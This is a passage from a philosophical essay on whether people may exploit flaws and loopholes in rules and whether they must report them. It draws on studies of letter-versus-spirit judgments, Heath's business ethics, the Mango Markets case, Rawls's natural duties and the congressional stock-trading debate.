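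The religious cases help Katz more. If God chose the words and foresaw every use of them, then perhaps anything the words allow really is allowed. But this argument needs a perfect author, and nobody would claim that the people who wrote the refund procedure were perfect. Believers also disagree about legalistic readings. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) point out in *Skirting the Sacred* that Hasidim and Misnagdim split over whether a legalistic approach to scripture was legitimate, though both groups considered themselves devout.

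As for misleading, suppose a man is selling a car that its previous owner crashed. When a buyer asks about accidents, he truthfully answers that he has driven it for six years without a scratch. This may differ somewhat morally from a lie, since the buyer drew the false conclusion himself. But the buyer has still paid too much for a damaged car, and most people would say the seller cheated him. Likewise, it may be worse to get 600 from the fund by signing a false statement than by using a procedure that requires no statement, but the other members lose the same amount in both cases.

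Katz's argument therefore seems to justify only loopholes that defeat a purpose not worth serving, and perhaps those in rules whose author meant the wording to be final. His own examples of legal advice fall on different sides of the line. In one, a lawyer tells a visitor from a brutal dictatorship to speak out against its government so that he will qualify for asylum. If he does, he really will be in danger at home, and asylum will protect him from persecution as intended, even though he arranged to need it. In the other, a man about to go bankrupt moves to a state that lets bankrupts keep their houses, and puts his money into a house there. If he owes 500,000 and spends his last 400,000 on the house, his creditors lose 400,000 they would otherwise have received. He stays rich by using an exemption meant to leave bankrupts with only basic necessities.

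A better argument for taking the wording seriously is that officials can dispute a rule's purpose as easily as those who profit from a loophole, and may describe the purpose so that it excludes whatever they dislike. If courts could punish anyone who defeated an unwritten purpose, people would often not know in advance what was a crime. But this is an argument about punishment. Someone who knows quite well what a rule is for can judge her own choices by that purpose without being unfair to herself.

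### How people judge letter and spirit

Most people seem to draw a similar distinction between what is illegal and what is blameworthy. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) gave participants stories in which someone broke either the letter of a law or its spirit. Parece and colleagues report that participants blamed people who broke only the spirit but not those who broke only the letter. But when asked which acts violated the law, they picked the ones that broke the letter.

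Garcia and colleagues ran five studies with people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. In three of them, participants imagined committing a driving or parking offence and said whether it was legal, whether it violated the law's intention, and whether they should get a ticket. Each person read only one version of the story. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each judgment.

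| What the participant imagined doing | Illegal | Against the law's intention | Should get a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 57 mph where the limit is 55 | 75.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Driving at 87 mph on the same road | 90.2 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Parking across the line, next to a wall | 87.1 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Parking across the line, into another space | 93.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Using a disabled bay while disabled, but in a car without the right plate | 83.3 | 36.7 | 56.7 |
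| Using a disabled bay while healthy, in a car with the right plate | 23.3 | 80.0 | 33.3 |

The 81 people in the speeding study hardly differed over what was legal, but none of those driving at 57 thought they deserved a ticket. This could just mean that people forgive small offences, so the parking study, with 61 people, kept the offence the same and changed only what was on the other side of the line. Half of those who parked next to the wall still thought they should get a ticket. Many people seem to think that breaking only the letter of the law is enough to deserve a penalty, at least when the penalty is small.

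Only the study of disabled bays, which had 60 participants, bears on loopholes, because the healthy driver obeyed the rule as written. Garcia and colleagues emphasise that a third of participants would still have ticketed him. But more than half would have ticketed the disabled driver, who did nothing to defeat the rule's purpose. The difference fell just short of statistical significance and may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a rule's spirit matters more than its letter. Nearly a quarter of participants also misunderstood the rule and thought the healthy driver had acted illegally. If all of them wanted him ticketed, only one participant in ten wanted a ticket for an act they believed was legal.

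This fits the results of Hannikainen and colleagues better than it may seem. A ticket is a legal penalty, and someone can find the healthy driver contemptible without thinking that a warden should fine him. If Garcia and colleagues had asked about blame, they might well have found the opposite.

Their other two studies measured how closely the judgments correlate. When 122 people rated cases of speeding, an undeclared fee of $500 and a catch of two fish over the limit, those who thought the act violated the law's intention were more likely to want a penalty, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.67. The last study used a news report about a homeowner in Georgia who had shot dead a 72-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease. The local sheriff thought the state's "stand-your-ground" law might cover the shooting. Among 40 viewers, blaming the homeowner correlated at 0.60 with thinking that he had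 violated the law's intention. People may blame him because they think the law wasn't meant for such cases, but the causation could equally run the other way.

Parece and colleagues studied a smaller kind of loophole, in which one person deliberately misunderstands another. They recruited 360 American adults, each of whom read 12 short stories about someone who complied with a request, refused it or found a loophole in it. Half read stories involving no moral wrong. In one, a housemate tells Omar not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he bounces his basketball in the living room. The other half read stories about moral wrongs, such as one in which Finn takes a parcel from a neighbour's porch. When a friend tells him to put that parcel back, he does so and takes a different one.

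Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much trouble each person would get into. In the neutral stories, they expected loopholes to cause about 1.1 points less trouble than refusal, and found them funnier by a similar margin. In the moral stories, the difference in trouble shrank to 0.25, which could easily be due to chance, and participants no longer found the loopholes funny.

A second experiment did find a difference. Another 150 people compared the loophole directly with refusal and chose the one that would cause more trouble. Parece and colleagues' statistical model implies that people chose the loophole about 15% of the time in the neutral stories and 32% of the time in the moral ones. So even when the loophole involved a moral wrong, people chose open refusal as the more troublesome option about two-thirds of the time.

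Participants in both experiments judged how much trouble the person would be in, which isn't quite the same as how wrongly he acted. Still, the stories suggest why a loophole excuses Omar more than Finn. Stealing a second parcel is wrong whatever Finn's friend said, so the loophole in her words doesn't help him. Bouncing a ball in the living room, as Omar does, is objectionable mainly because the housemate wouldn't like it. The finder of the refund fault is like Omar if only the scheme's rules could make it wrong to take the money. If taking it would be unfair to the other members anyway, she is like Finn.

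### Competing hard

Business seems to be an exception, because people in business are allowed to do things to each other that would be unkind or unfair elsewhere. A shop can cut its prices even if this ruins the shop across the street. If the rules of the market can excuse this, perhaps they can also excuse exploiting a flaw. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath explains where this permission comes from, and his explanation implies that it has limits.

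Heath sees competition as a prisoner's dilemma that society sets up on purpose. If every runner trains for three hours a day, the most gifted one will probably win, just as she would if nobody trained. The runners might all prefer to agree to train less, but society encourages them to compete because spectators enjoy the result. Similarly, sellers would earn more if none of them cut prices, but antitrust law forbids them to agree not to. As a result, buyers pay less, and everyone can tell from the prices how scarce things are.

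The permission to compete depends on the benefits to other people. Heath calls a competition healthy if those benefits outweigh what the competitors lose. An athlete who trains or takes steroids forces the others to do the same, but steroids damage their health. The athletes are only trying to win, so the rules have to steer them towards training and away from drugs.

In a later collection of essays, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath builds an account of business ethics on this idea, called the market failures approach. Economists say that an outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. In theory, competition leads to such an outcome if buyers and sellers know what they are trading, no costs fall on outsiders, and no firm is powerful enough to set prices. A market failure is a case where one of these conditions doesn't hold. Firms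 may seek profit because doing so tends to make the economy efficient, and they may not profit from market failures, because this, in Heath's words, "undermines the social benefits that justify the profit orientation". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that firms should

- keep the costs they impose on outsiders to a minimum;
- reduce differences in information between themselves and the people they deal with;
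- not take advantage of the fact that their ownership is spread among many people;
- not put up barriers that keep competitors out;
- not oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections;
- not seek tariffs or other protection;
- not behave opportunistically.

He also tells firms not to game the rules by following their letter and ignoring their spirit.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 heaters a year and finds two ways to save 10 on each. It can use a better process, or it can legally dump its waste in a river, which costs people downstream 15 per heater. Either way the factory saves 10,000 a year, which goes to its customers if competition forces it to lower its price by 10. But society as a whole gains 10,000 from the better process and loses 5,000 from the dumping. The factory's profits are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether it has done what competition is supposed to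 reward.

Heath's duty not to oppose corrective regulation applies when someone proposes to ban the dumping. A factory that lobbies against the ban is entrenching a flaw, even if every step of its campaign is legal. The duty requires the factory to stand aside, but doesn't clearly require it to propose the ban itself. Whether people must repair the rules they have power over is a further question.

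Heath's account also explains why someone who finds the refund fault can't appeal to the permission to compete to justify exploiting it. He distinguishes dealings in a market from dealings within an organisation, where people are supposed to cooperate and stricter standards apply. The members of the refund scheme aren't rivals, and nobody outside it benefits if they try to outwit each other.

One objection to the market failures approach is that real markets never meet the ideal conditions. This matters more because, as Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956, fulfilling one condition can make things worse if another fails. Suppose that buyers would purchase 100 − *p* tonnes of a chemical at a price of *p*, and that making each tonne costs 20 and does 40 worth of damage to people nearby. A single firm would maximise its profit by selling 40 tonnes at 60. If competitors entered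 the market, they would push the price down to 20 and sales up to 80 tonnes.

| | One firm | Many competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes sold | 40 | 80 |
| Buyers' gain | 800 | 3,200 |
| Profit | 1,600 | 0 |
| Damage to people nearby | −1,600 | −3,200 |
| Total | 800 | 0 |

A firm that followed the duty not to keep competitors out would eliminate the entire 800, because competition would double the pollution. If all the firms also paid for the damage, competition would lead to a price of 60, sales of 40 tonnes and a total of 800 again. Heath's duties can therefore work well together, but a firm that follows one of them while everyone ignores another may do harm.

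Heath answers part of this objection by saying that firms should take guidance from the policy objectives behind the regulations they work under, as well as from the conditions of an ideal market. If regulators have weighed the pollution against the high price, a firm can respect their aim without redesigning the market on its own. His test of healthy competition also compares benefits with losses, which doesn't require perfection. Some other market failure is very unlikely to make it good for a firm to hide a dangerous defect from its customers. The objection is more serious when a firm has to judge a complicated market that no regulator has considered.

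Another objection is that efficiency is too thin a basis for ethics. Heath chose it to avoid resting business ethics on disputed ideas about equality or justice. But a society in which one person owns everything can be Pareto-optimal, since nobody else can gain unless he loses. Efficiency also doesn't easily explain what is wrong with simply taking money. If the refund scheme could handle the finder's claims at no cost, her 600 would move from the other members to her and nothing would be wasted. Heath can call her behaviour opportunistic and point out that it will make people spend money on checks or stop them from joining such schemes. That is true, but these effects don't seem to be the main reason the other members would object.

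The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that Heath relies on unstated ideas about fairness or the greatest good, and asks why a firm should care about efficiency when it could make more money within the law. Hume's knave could raise the same question about motives against any moral theory. The reviewer also worries that Heath's approach would make it wrong for firms to engage in activities that happen to benefit outsiders, because this too departs from the ideal market. But such a firm isn't profiting from a market failure, and the duty on Heath's list covers only harmful effects. The charge about fairness is harder to answer. Heath claims that his approach demands as much as a theory can without becoming anti-capitalist. Even if he is right, people may owe each other more than efficiency requires, and the earlier argument from fair play gives one reason to think so.

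### Mango Markets

In October 2022 a trader called Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a platform where people traded and lent cryptocurrency without a bank or broker. Its software made loans automatically against the current value of users' positions on the platform, including positions in a contract that followed the price of the platform's own token, MNGO.

In a simplified example of how someone could exploit this, a trader opens two accounts and uses them to bet against each other on the price of 1,000 tokens, which cost 1 each. He then buys tokens on other exchanges until the price reaches 10. One account now shows a profit of 9,000 and the other a loss of 9,000, so he has gained nothing overall. But if the software assesses each account separately, he can borrow against the profit. He withdraws the loan and abandons both accounts. When he stops buying and the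 price falls, the profit that secured the loan disappears.

WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how Eisenberg did this with purchases on three other platforms. He then sold his tokens, and as the price fell he borrowed against the account that had bet on a fall, until he had borrowed nearly everything on the platform. Four days later he announced on Twitter what he had done, calling it a "highly profitable trading strategy" and a set of "legal open market actions". He returned $67 million in a settlement with the platform's governing organisation, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

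Supporters of cryptocurrency sometimes say that code is law, meaning that people may do whatever the software lets them do. Eisenberg's lawyers made a similar argument. In 2024 a jury rejected it and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, the U.S. Department of Justice announced.

In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He set aside the two commodities convictions because he found too little to connect the offences with New York, where prosecutors had brought the case. Eisenberg was in Puerto Rico at the time of the alleged offences, as Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* notes. The ruling on those two convictions left prosecutors free to consider charging him again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

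The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, which requires a false statement that matters to the victim's decision. The judge found no evidence of one. The platform had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay a loan. Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button, Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was worth something. The judge answered that the software measured the collateral on its own, and that the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral".

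Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that they argued in a December 2025 brief that borrowing means intending to repay. They also said the judge overlooked the platform's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. There seems to have been no decision on the appeal by early October 2026.

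Even if the acquittal stands, it won't establish that code is law. The judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO. WilmerHale points out that Mango's permissive software was relevant to what he told Mango, but not to whether he could lawfully manipulate prices on three other exchanges. The decision concerned where prosecutors may bring a case and what counts as a false statement, and a person can act badly without lying to anyone.

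The best moral argument for Eisenberg is that the other users had consented. If everyone who put money into Mango Markets understood that anyone might take whatever the software would release, they have no more reason to complain than a poker player who falls for a bluff. But the user guide suggests they understood that borrowers would pay interest and keep up their collateral. Prosecutors add that the people running the platform paused it in response to what he did. That is weaker evidence, because sports officials can change a rule after a surprising goal without thinking the goal was unfair.

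Heath's account gives a further reason to think that Eisenberg acted wrongly. Traders are justified in competing for profit partly because their trading makes prices more informative. Someone who thought that MNGO was overpriced could have bet on a fall and been rewarded for being right. Eisenberg instead made money by creating a false price and getting the platform's software to accept it. He also could not say that the harm was too small to notice, since he emptied the platform.

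A later case was decided on the same legal point, though its victims are less sympathetic. Prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking about $25 million in 12 seconds from automated trading programs on the Ethereum network. These programs watch for large orders, buy just before them, and sell once those orders have pushed up the price. The brothers placed eight orders as bait and, after the programs had bought, replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens. According to UA.News' *Суд США оправдал братьев по делу Ethereum на $25 млн* (2026), relaying a CoinDesk report, the jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke later acquitted the brothers because prosecutors had not proved a material false statement. She described Ethereum as an adversarial environment with no terms of use, and stressed that she was judging whether their conduct was legal, not whether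 it was moral.

Morally, the owners of those programs have a weaker complaint than Mango's depositors. They made their money by getting in ahead of other people's orders, which the network also allowed, so they can hardly say that the brothers took advantage of their restraint. The brothers may still have acted wrongly, but the owners are in a poor position to object that the rules should have protected them.

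## Must someone who can repair the flaw do so?

A finder who decides not to take the 600 still has to decide whether to tell anyone about the fault. The argument that she must report it runs as follows:

1. She can have the fault closed at small cost to herself.
2. Leaving it open exposes other people to a much larger expected loss.
3. Nobody else is better placed to act.
4. Someone in that position ought to act.

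In the refund scheme, reporting the fault costs her 20 and saves the other members an expected 2,000. The managers could fix it more easily than she could, but only after someone tells them about it.

The third premise looks weaker if several members know of the fault. Suppose each cares enough about the fund to value closing the fault at 100, while reporting it still costs her 20. A member who reports gains 80, while one who keeps quiet gains 100 if someone else reports and nothing otherwise. If everyone reasons alike, this volunteer's dilemma has an equilibrium in which each member faces a 20% chance that all the others keep quiet, which makes her indifferent between reporting and keeping quiet.

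| Members who know | Chance that each keeps quiet | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

The fault is more likely to go unrepaired when more people know about it. If the duty to report lapsed whenever someone else could act equally well, it would often lapse for everyone. It is safer for each member to report unless she knows someone else has, since a duplicate report wastes only 20.

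### The natural duty of justice

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) supports the fourth premise. Rawls distinguishes obligations, which people take on through voluntary acts such as joining a scheme or standing for office, from natural duties, which bind them whatever they have agreed to. The most important natural duty, in his view, is to support and further just institutions. This duty requires people to comply with the just institutions that apply to them and, when the burden on them is not too great, to help establish just arrangements that do not yet exist.

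A natural duty to report the fault would go further than fair play, which requires a member to do her part as the scheme's rules define it. Those rules don't mention reporting faults. A natural duty would also bind someone outside the scheme, such as a visitor who notices the fault while helping his mother with her form.

Rawls was writing mainly about a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and legal system. His duty of mutual aid may fit a private fund better. It requires people to help someone in need or jeopardy if they can do so without excessive risk or loss.

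Rawls defends these duties by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Suppose one of the 10,000 members will find such a fault this year, and nobody knows which. A duty to report it costs each member 0.002 in expectation and saves her 0.20. If the finder would otherwise have exploited the fault, the duty costs each member 0.062, including the lost chance of taking the 600, and saves her 0.29. The members would agree to the duty in either case. Rawls puts less weight on this balance of gains than on the value of living among people who can count on one another for help.

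Klosko, in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, calls Rawls's arguments sketchy and unsatisfactory. A duty that ends when it becomes too burdensome seems a poor basis for military service or heavy taxes, but it could still be strong enough to require a report that costs 20.

### Does the forgone gain count as a cost?

Rawls words the limit on the duty to further just arrangements in two ways. In one passage the duty applies if people can fulfil it without "too much cost", and in another if the cost is "little". A cost of 20 meets both conditions. But a finder who would otherwise have exploited the fault also gives up 600, and the total of 620 fails the second condition.

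There is a case for counting the 600. The finder will be 620 worse off than she could have been, and if she is behind on her rent, she will feel the loss. Rawls recognises acts that are good but not required, and says that many of them would be required if they involved no loss or risk to the person doing them. On this view, a poor finder who reports a lucrative flaw has done more than her duty.

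The case against counting the gain she would give up is that she had no right to it. Rawls holds that people have a natural duty of civility not to exploit the inevitable loopholes in rules to advance their own interests. If she must leave the 600 alone anyway, reporting the flaw doesn't deprive her of it. Counting the gain would also make the duty to repair a flaw weaker the more profitable the flaw was, so someone who could take 6 million could keep quiet about a flaw that someone who could take only 6 would have to report.

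The case against counting the lost gain seems stronger for the refund fault, but it assumes that exploiting the fault is wrong, so using the duty to repair to prove that would be circular. When exploiting a flaw is permissible, the lost gain does count. For example, a hockey player who discovered the curved blade before his rivals would give up a fair advantage by asking for a rule against it.

A finder may also have innocently relied on the money. Suppose the fund has overpaid a member by 50 a month for years, and she rented a more expensive flat because she thought the money was hers. If she reports the error, she may have to pay to end her lease. That payment is a real cost to her, although losing the future overpayments is not.

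### Allowing harm

A finder who exploits the fault does harm, while one who keeps quiet only allows it. Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Rawls finds it plausible that duties not to harm outweigh duties to help where the two are clearly distinct, though he adds that they often aren't.

The distinction helps to explain why abstaining seems so much better than exploiting, even though abstaining does nearly as much social damage in the refund scheme. But it doesn't show that abstaining is permissible. She would be excused from spending 20 to prevent an expected loss of 2,000 only if a loss she allows counted for less than a hundredth as much as an equal cost to herself.

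Some people who leave a flaw open can't say that they merely allow the harm. The programmer who wrote the faulty procedure created the danger, and the managers took on the job of preventing it. Someone who talks her colleagues out of an audit is acting to keep the flaw open.

A different defence is that reporting would be generous but isn't owed. The political theorist Daniel Butt considers a similar one in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*. Some libertarians hold that people acquire duties to help others only through their own voluntary acts. If so, a man lounging beside a swimming pool has no duty to pull out a drowning child, even if he need only put down his drink. Butt quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who thought that such a man violates nobody's rights but is still "a piece of moral slime". People don't usually condemn someone this way for failing to give to charity. Butt suggests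 that those who deny the duty may only mean that nobody should enforce it. If they blame the man, they already think he did something wrong.

People would probably also blame someone who finds a flaw and stays silent, though less harshly than someone who lets a child drown. The child faces death, while each member faces an expected loss of 0.20. People also rarely come across a drowning child, but an observant person might notice a fault every week, and reporting 50 a year at 20 each would cost her 1,000. It seems reasonable that she must report the serious ones and that reporting the rest is generous. There is also a good case against legally enforcing even the duty to report serious faults, because prosecutors would have to prove what people had noticed, and some people would protect themselves by not looking.

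### Does having profited strengthen the duty?

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young explains how people can be responsible for repairing something that isn't their fault. Her main example is sweatshops. No single shopper causes the conditions in them, and Young (2005) thinks it is usually wrong to blame shoppers. People usually assign responsibility by looking back to find who is at fault. Young adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. Even the victims share this responsibility, and people can fulfill it only by acting together.

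Some people can do more than others. Young (2006), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, proposes that they consider their power over the process, the privileges they get from it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning whether they belong to groups that can already act together. In the refund scheme, a finder who has drawn the 600 has the power and the privilege. The other members have the interest, and may have the collective ability if they can call a meeting and demand an audit, but they don't know about the flaw. The finder's report would inform them of it.

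Young's model fits a single finder less well in other respects. It bases responsibility on taking part in the system, so a visitor who noticed the fault would have none, and a member could end hers by resigning. Neither seems right, because a report from either would take as little effort and help as much as one from a current member. The model also calls for collective action, which the finder doesn't need if one message will get the fault fixed. It is better suited to something like an unfair tax rule, which no taxpayer can repair alone.

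Butt deals more directly with profit. In his example, a woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a topiarist to cut her hedge into a peacock. An enemy swaps the note, and the topiarist cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour is delighted when he comes home, because he had meant to order the same peacock himself for £1,000. Butt thinks the neighbour ought to give the woman the money, although he has done nothing wrong. If he condemns the trick but keeps the benefit, he is taking advantage of a wrong at the victim's expense.

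Butt's principle is about innocent beneficiaries. A finder who knowingly drew the 600 has to repay it as a wrongdoer, if the earlier arguments are sound, and Butt (2007), in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, is inclined to put the wrongdoer's duty to the victim before anyone else's. The principle would apply if a thief used the fault to send 600 to another member's account, intending to collect it later, and then disappeared. Butt would ask the member to give the money back, but not to end up worse off than if the theft had never happened. If she has paid 60 in bank charges on it, she owes 540. Butt also thinks people have a duty to look into where their advantages come from, so not reading her statements wouldn't excuse her.

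The same limit makes it harder for her to argue that reporting the fault is too expensive. She can take the 20 out of the 600, return the rest, and be no worse off than before. Butt's principle, however, concerns the effects of a past wrong, so a member who returned the money but did not report the fault might satisfy it while leaving the fund open to further theft.

Philosophers disagree about how far the principle reaches. Barry and Wiens (2014) complain that its defenders have neglected cases where it is implausible that beneficiaries have duties to the victims. Suppose the theft frightens people away from the fund, and a rival fund grows and cuts its fees. It is hard to believe that the rival's members must compensate the victims. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) argues that beneficiaries are strongly required to give up the gain only if other factors are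 present. An obvious difference between the two cases is that the 600 in the member's account is the fund's money, whereas the rival's lower fees are not.

*Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* distinguishes the duty to give up a gain from a duty to give it to the victims. If the member sent the 600 to a hospital, she would no longer profit, but the fund would be no better off. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen goes further by challenging the idea that innocent people have a duty not to benefit from injustice.

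The duty to report the refund fault doesn't depend on this dispute, because even a member who has gained nothing can prevent a large loss with little effort. A member who has profited has less excuse for not reporting it, and may also owe something to the people who lost.

### Ability and authority

Someone who finds a flaw can sometimes repair it herself. Suppose she is a programmer, and a manager has left a password in view that would let her rewrite the refund procedure tonight. She can change the system, but only the managers and the members who appoint them have the authority to do so.

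She may be wrong about the fault. The step that would overpay her may also be the one that lets the scheme pay 40 widows whose records are incomplete. This danger grows with the number of people who can act alone. If ten programmers all see a useful feature that looks like a flaw, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it and removing it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

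Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If the programmers instead report what they think they have found, the managers will receive about one mistaken report, which they can check and ignore.

Even if she is right, the fund isn't hers to redesign. Rawls says that citizens of a roughly just democracy normally have to comply with the majority's decision but need not agree with it. So a member who loses a vote on the refund rules can keep arguing, but she shouldn't secretly change the software.

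Acting alone is easier to defend if waiting would do great harm and the managers can easily undo what she does. Suppose thieves are draining 5,000 an hour and nobody in charge will answer the phone for 48 hours. Waiting would cost the fund 240,000, while suspending refunds would delay some honest claims by two days. She should suspend refunds and tell the managers as soon as she can. The emergency doesn't also entitle her to decide who qualifies for a refund.

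If the managers ignore her report, she still isn't entitled to take the money, because the loss would fall on members who didn't ignore it. A second report, like the first, is worth its small cost even if it will probably fail, so one unanswered email doesn't fulfill her duty. She can write again with an estimate of the loss, and then go to the auditor or a regulator. If the managers threaten to expel or sue her, her costs may rise far above 20, and she may no longer be obliged to persist.

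Telling all the members would press the managers to act, but it would also alert potential thieves. If the fault would otherwise go unfixed for ten years, the expected loss from silence is about 20,000. Going public would do less harm only if the chance of a thief taking 200,000 before the managers reacted was below 10%. She can reduce that risk by saying that the refunds are insecure without explaining how. People who report software flaws often use deadlines to deal with the same problem.

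### Flaws that protect people

Some systems don't deserve repair. In the summer of 1940, Jewish refugees in Lithuania needed a destination to get Japanese transit visas. Jan Zwartendijk, the acting Dutch consul in Kaunas, wrote in their papers that the Dutch colony of Curaçao required no visa. He left out that they would need the governor's permission to land. Relying on these notes, the Japanese vice-consul, Chiune Sugihara, issued transit visas to many of them. A clerk who reported the omission would have been repairing the visa system, but he would also have helped to trap the people escaping through it.

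The natural duty of justice gives the clerk no reason to report, because it is a duty to further just arrangements. Rawls adds that nobody has to accept the denial of basic liberties, and he doubts that minorities who have long suffered injustice must obey the laws responsible for it. But he thinks people in a nearly just society should put up with some unjust laws, so a taxpayer who thinks his rate is a few points too high can't claim to be in the refugees' position.

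Many flaws protect some people and enrich others. Suppose the refund scheme unjustly excludes 300 members who have had a certain illness, and the fault lets each of them recover 100 they were owed. Another 50 members use it to take 400 each to which they have no claim. Closing the fault would stop the second group from taking 20,000, but the first group would lose 30,000. The finder should press the managers to end the exclusion and close the fault together. If they would close the fault but keep the exclusion, she has good reason to say nothing for now.

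Even here, closing the loophole might help get the unjust rule repealed. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. A loophole can keep an unjust rule in force by sparing people with good lawyers, who would otherwise campaign against it. But closing the loophole harms the rule's present victims for the sake of a reform that may never come. That might be a reasonable risk with an unfair parking rule, but taking it in Kaunas would have been monstrous.

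### Members of Congress and their shares

The person who finds the refund fault has to persuade others to fix it, but members of the US Congress can change the rules on their own shareholdings, including shares in companies they regulate. Heath's duty not to oppose corrective regulation is too weak for them, because the rules will stay as they are if legislators only refrain from opposing changes.

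The STOCK Act of 2012 bars members of Congress from trading on non-public information learned through their office. The ban is hard to enforce because a prosecutor has to show what a member knew and when. Members may otherwise trade individual shares. They must disclose each trade within 30 days of receiving notice of it and within 45 days of making it, as WSOC-TV's *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, Supreme Court* explains.

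Researchers disagree about whether members of Congress profit from what they know. Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues (2004) reported that the shares senators bought between 1993 and 1998 beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month, or more than 10 points a year. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller (2013), in *Capitol Losses*, found that the average member's portfolio trailed the market by two to three points a year between 2004 and 2008. William Belmont and colleagues (2022) found no sign that members beat the market on average with trades made after the STOCK Act. Shang-Jin Wei and Yifan Zhou (2025) compared members who became congressional leaders with similar colleagues, and found that the leaders did no better before they were promoted but far better afterwards.

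These findings may be compatible. If 20 of 500 members had an advantage of 10 points a year and the others had none, the average advantage would be 0.4 points, which would be very hard to distinguish from luck. The studies of averages therefore make widespread profiteering unlikely, but they don't rule out a few people who do very well. The results for leaders come from a small group, though, and high returns don't prove that anyone used inside information.

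Returns are also weak evidence of the other danger, that members will vote to protect what they own. A senator with $500,000 in a drug company would lose $40,000 if a bill to lower drug prices cut the value of its shares by 8%. That gives her a reason to vote against the bill even if her investments have always done badly and she knows nothing that the public doesn't.

On 22 July 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying publicly traded shares. CBS News' *House passes bill to limit stock purchases by members of Congress* (2026) calls it the Stop Insider Trading Act. The vote was 232 to 198, mostly along party lines. Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026) reports that Democrats objected to an unrelated voter identification provision, which they called a poison pill.

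No ban had become law by early December, when House Republicans tried again with a bill that covered only members of Congress and their families. Griffiths (2026), in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*, notes that the bill didn't require members to sell shares they already owned, and that people in both parties wanted something stronger. Republican leaders withdrew it and planned a vote the following week on a replacement that also covered the president, the vice-president and the Supreme Court. WSOC-TV reports that this version would ban purchases, require seven days' notice of any sale and impose financial penalties. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised that his party would pass a comprehensive ban in January, after it took control of the House.

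A ban on purchases would stop members from buying before good news. Requiring advance notice of sales would make it harder for them to sell before bad news, because other investors could sell first. But the senator with 500,000 in a drug company could keep her shares, and she would still lose 40,000 if the bill on drug prices passed. Only a duty to sell the shares, or to hand control of them to someone who doesn't tell her what she owns, would remove her financial interest in the bill's defeat.

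It is hard to tell from the votes who is entrenching the practice. A member who wants to keep trading can support a ban that includes a provision the other party will reject, then say she voted for a ban. Another who wants a ban may vote against the same bill because of its voter identification provision. Members who oppose forced sales can also argue that the resulting taxes would discourage people with savings from running for office.

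Some members trade while campaigning for a ban. Unterreiner suggests in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* that people's duty to give up the benefits of an injustice may depend on their intentions in acquiring and using them, so someone who opposes the injustice might owe less. That could excuse a member who inherited her shares and can't easily sell them. It is a weaker excuse for one who keeps buying, because she could stop without waiting for a law. Rawls also thinks that people who take public office acquire obligations to the citizens whose trust they sought, which an ordinary investor doesn't have.

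### Recusal and outside rule-makers

Recusal means that a person with a stake in a decision takes no part in it. It works well in a court, where another judge can hear the case. It would also work on the refund scheme's rules committee if one of its nine members was drawing the 600. In Congress, nobody can fill in for an absent member. If a representative had to sit out every vote that affected a company in her portfolio, about 760,000 constituents would go unrepresented in those votes.

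Recusal also prevents people from acting on a conflict of interest, but not from leaving things as they are. Suppose a committee chair who owns shares steps aside from a bill to ban trading, and nobody else puts it on the agenda. He has protected his shares as effectively as if he had opposed the bill. Recusal therefore works better against members who might give themselves a new privilege than against members who benefit from an old one.

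Outside rule-makers can act when the people with a stake would rather wait. After an expenses scandal in 2009, the British Parliament gave control of its members' expenses, and later their pay, to the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority. Some American states use commissions to draw electoral districts. But voters can't remove such a body directly, and it may know less than legislators do about their work. The legislators it would constrain may also have to create it. British MPs did so only after a newspaper had published their claims, and Congress would have to vote for one too.

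Delaying a rule may make that vote easier. The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution prevents a change in congressional pay from taking effect until after the next House election. Congress could postpone a trading ban in the same way, but most members who stand again are re-elected, so many would still be voting on their own shares. If the delay were ten years, fewer members would have a personal stake in the vote, but the flaw would remain during that time.

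## May one go on using a flaw while rivals use it too?

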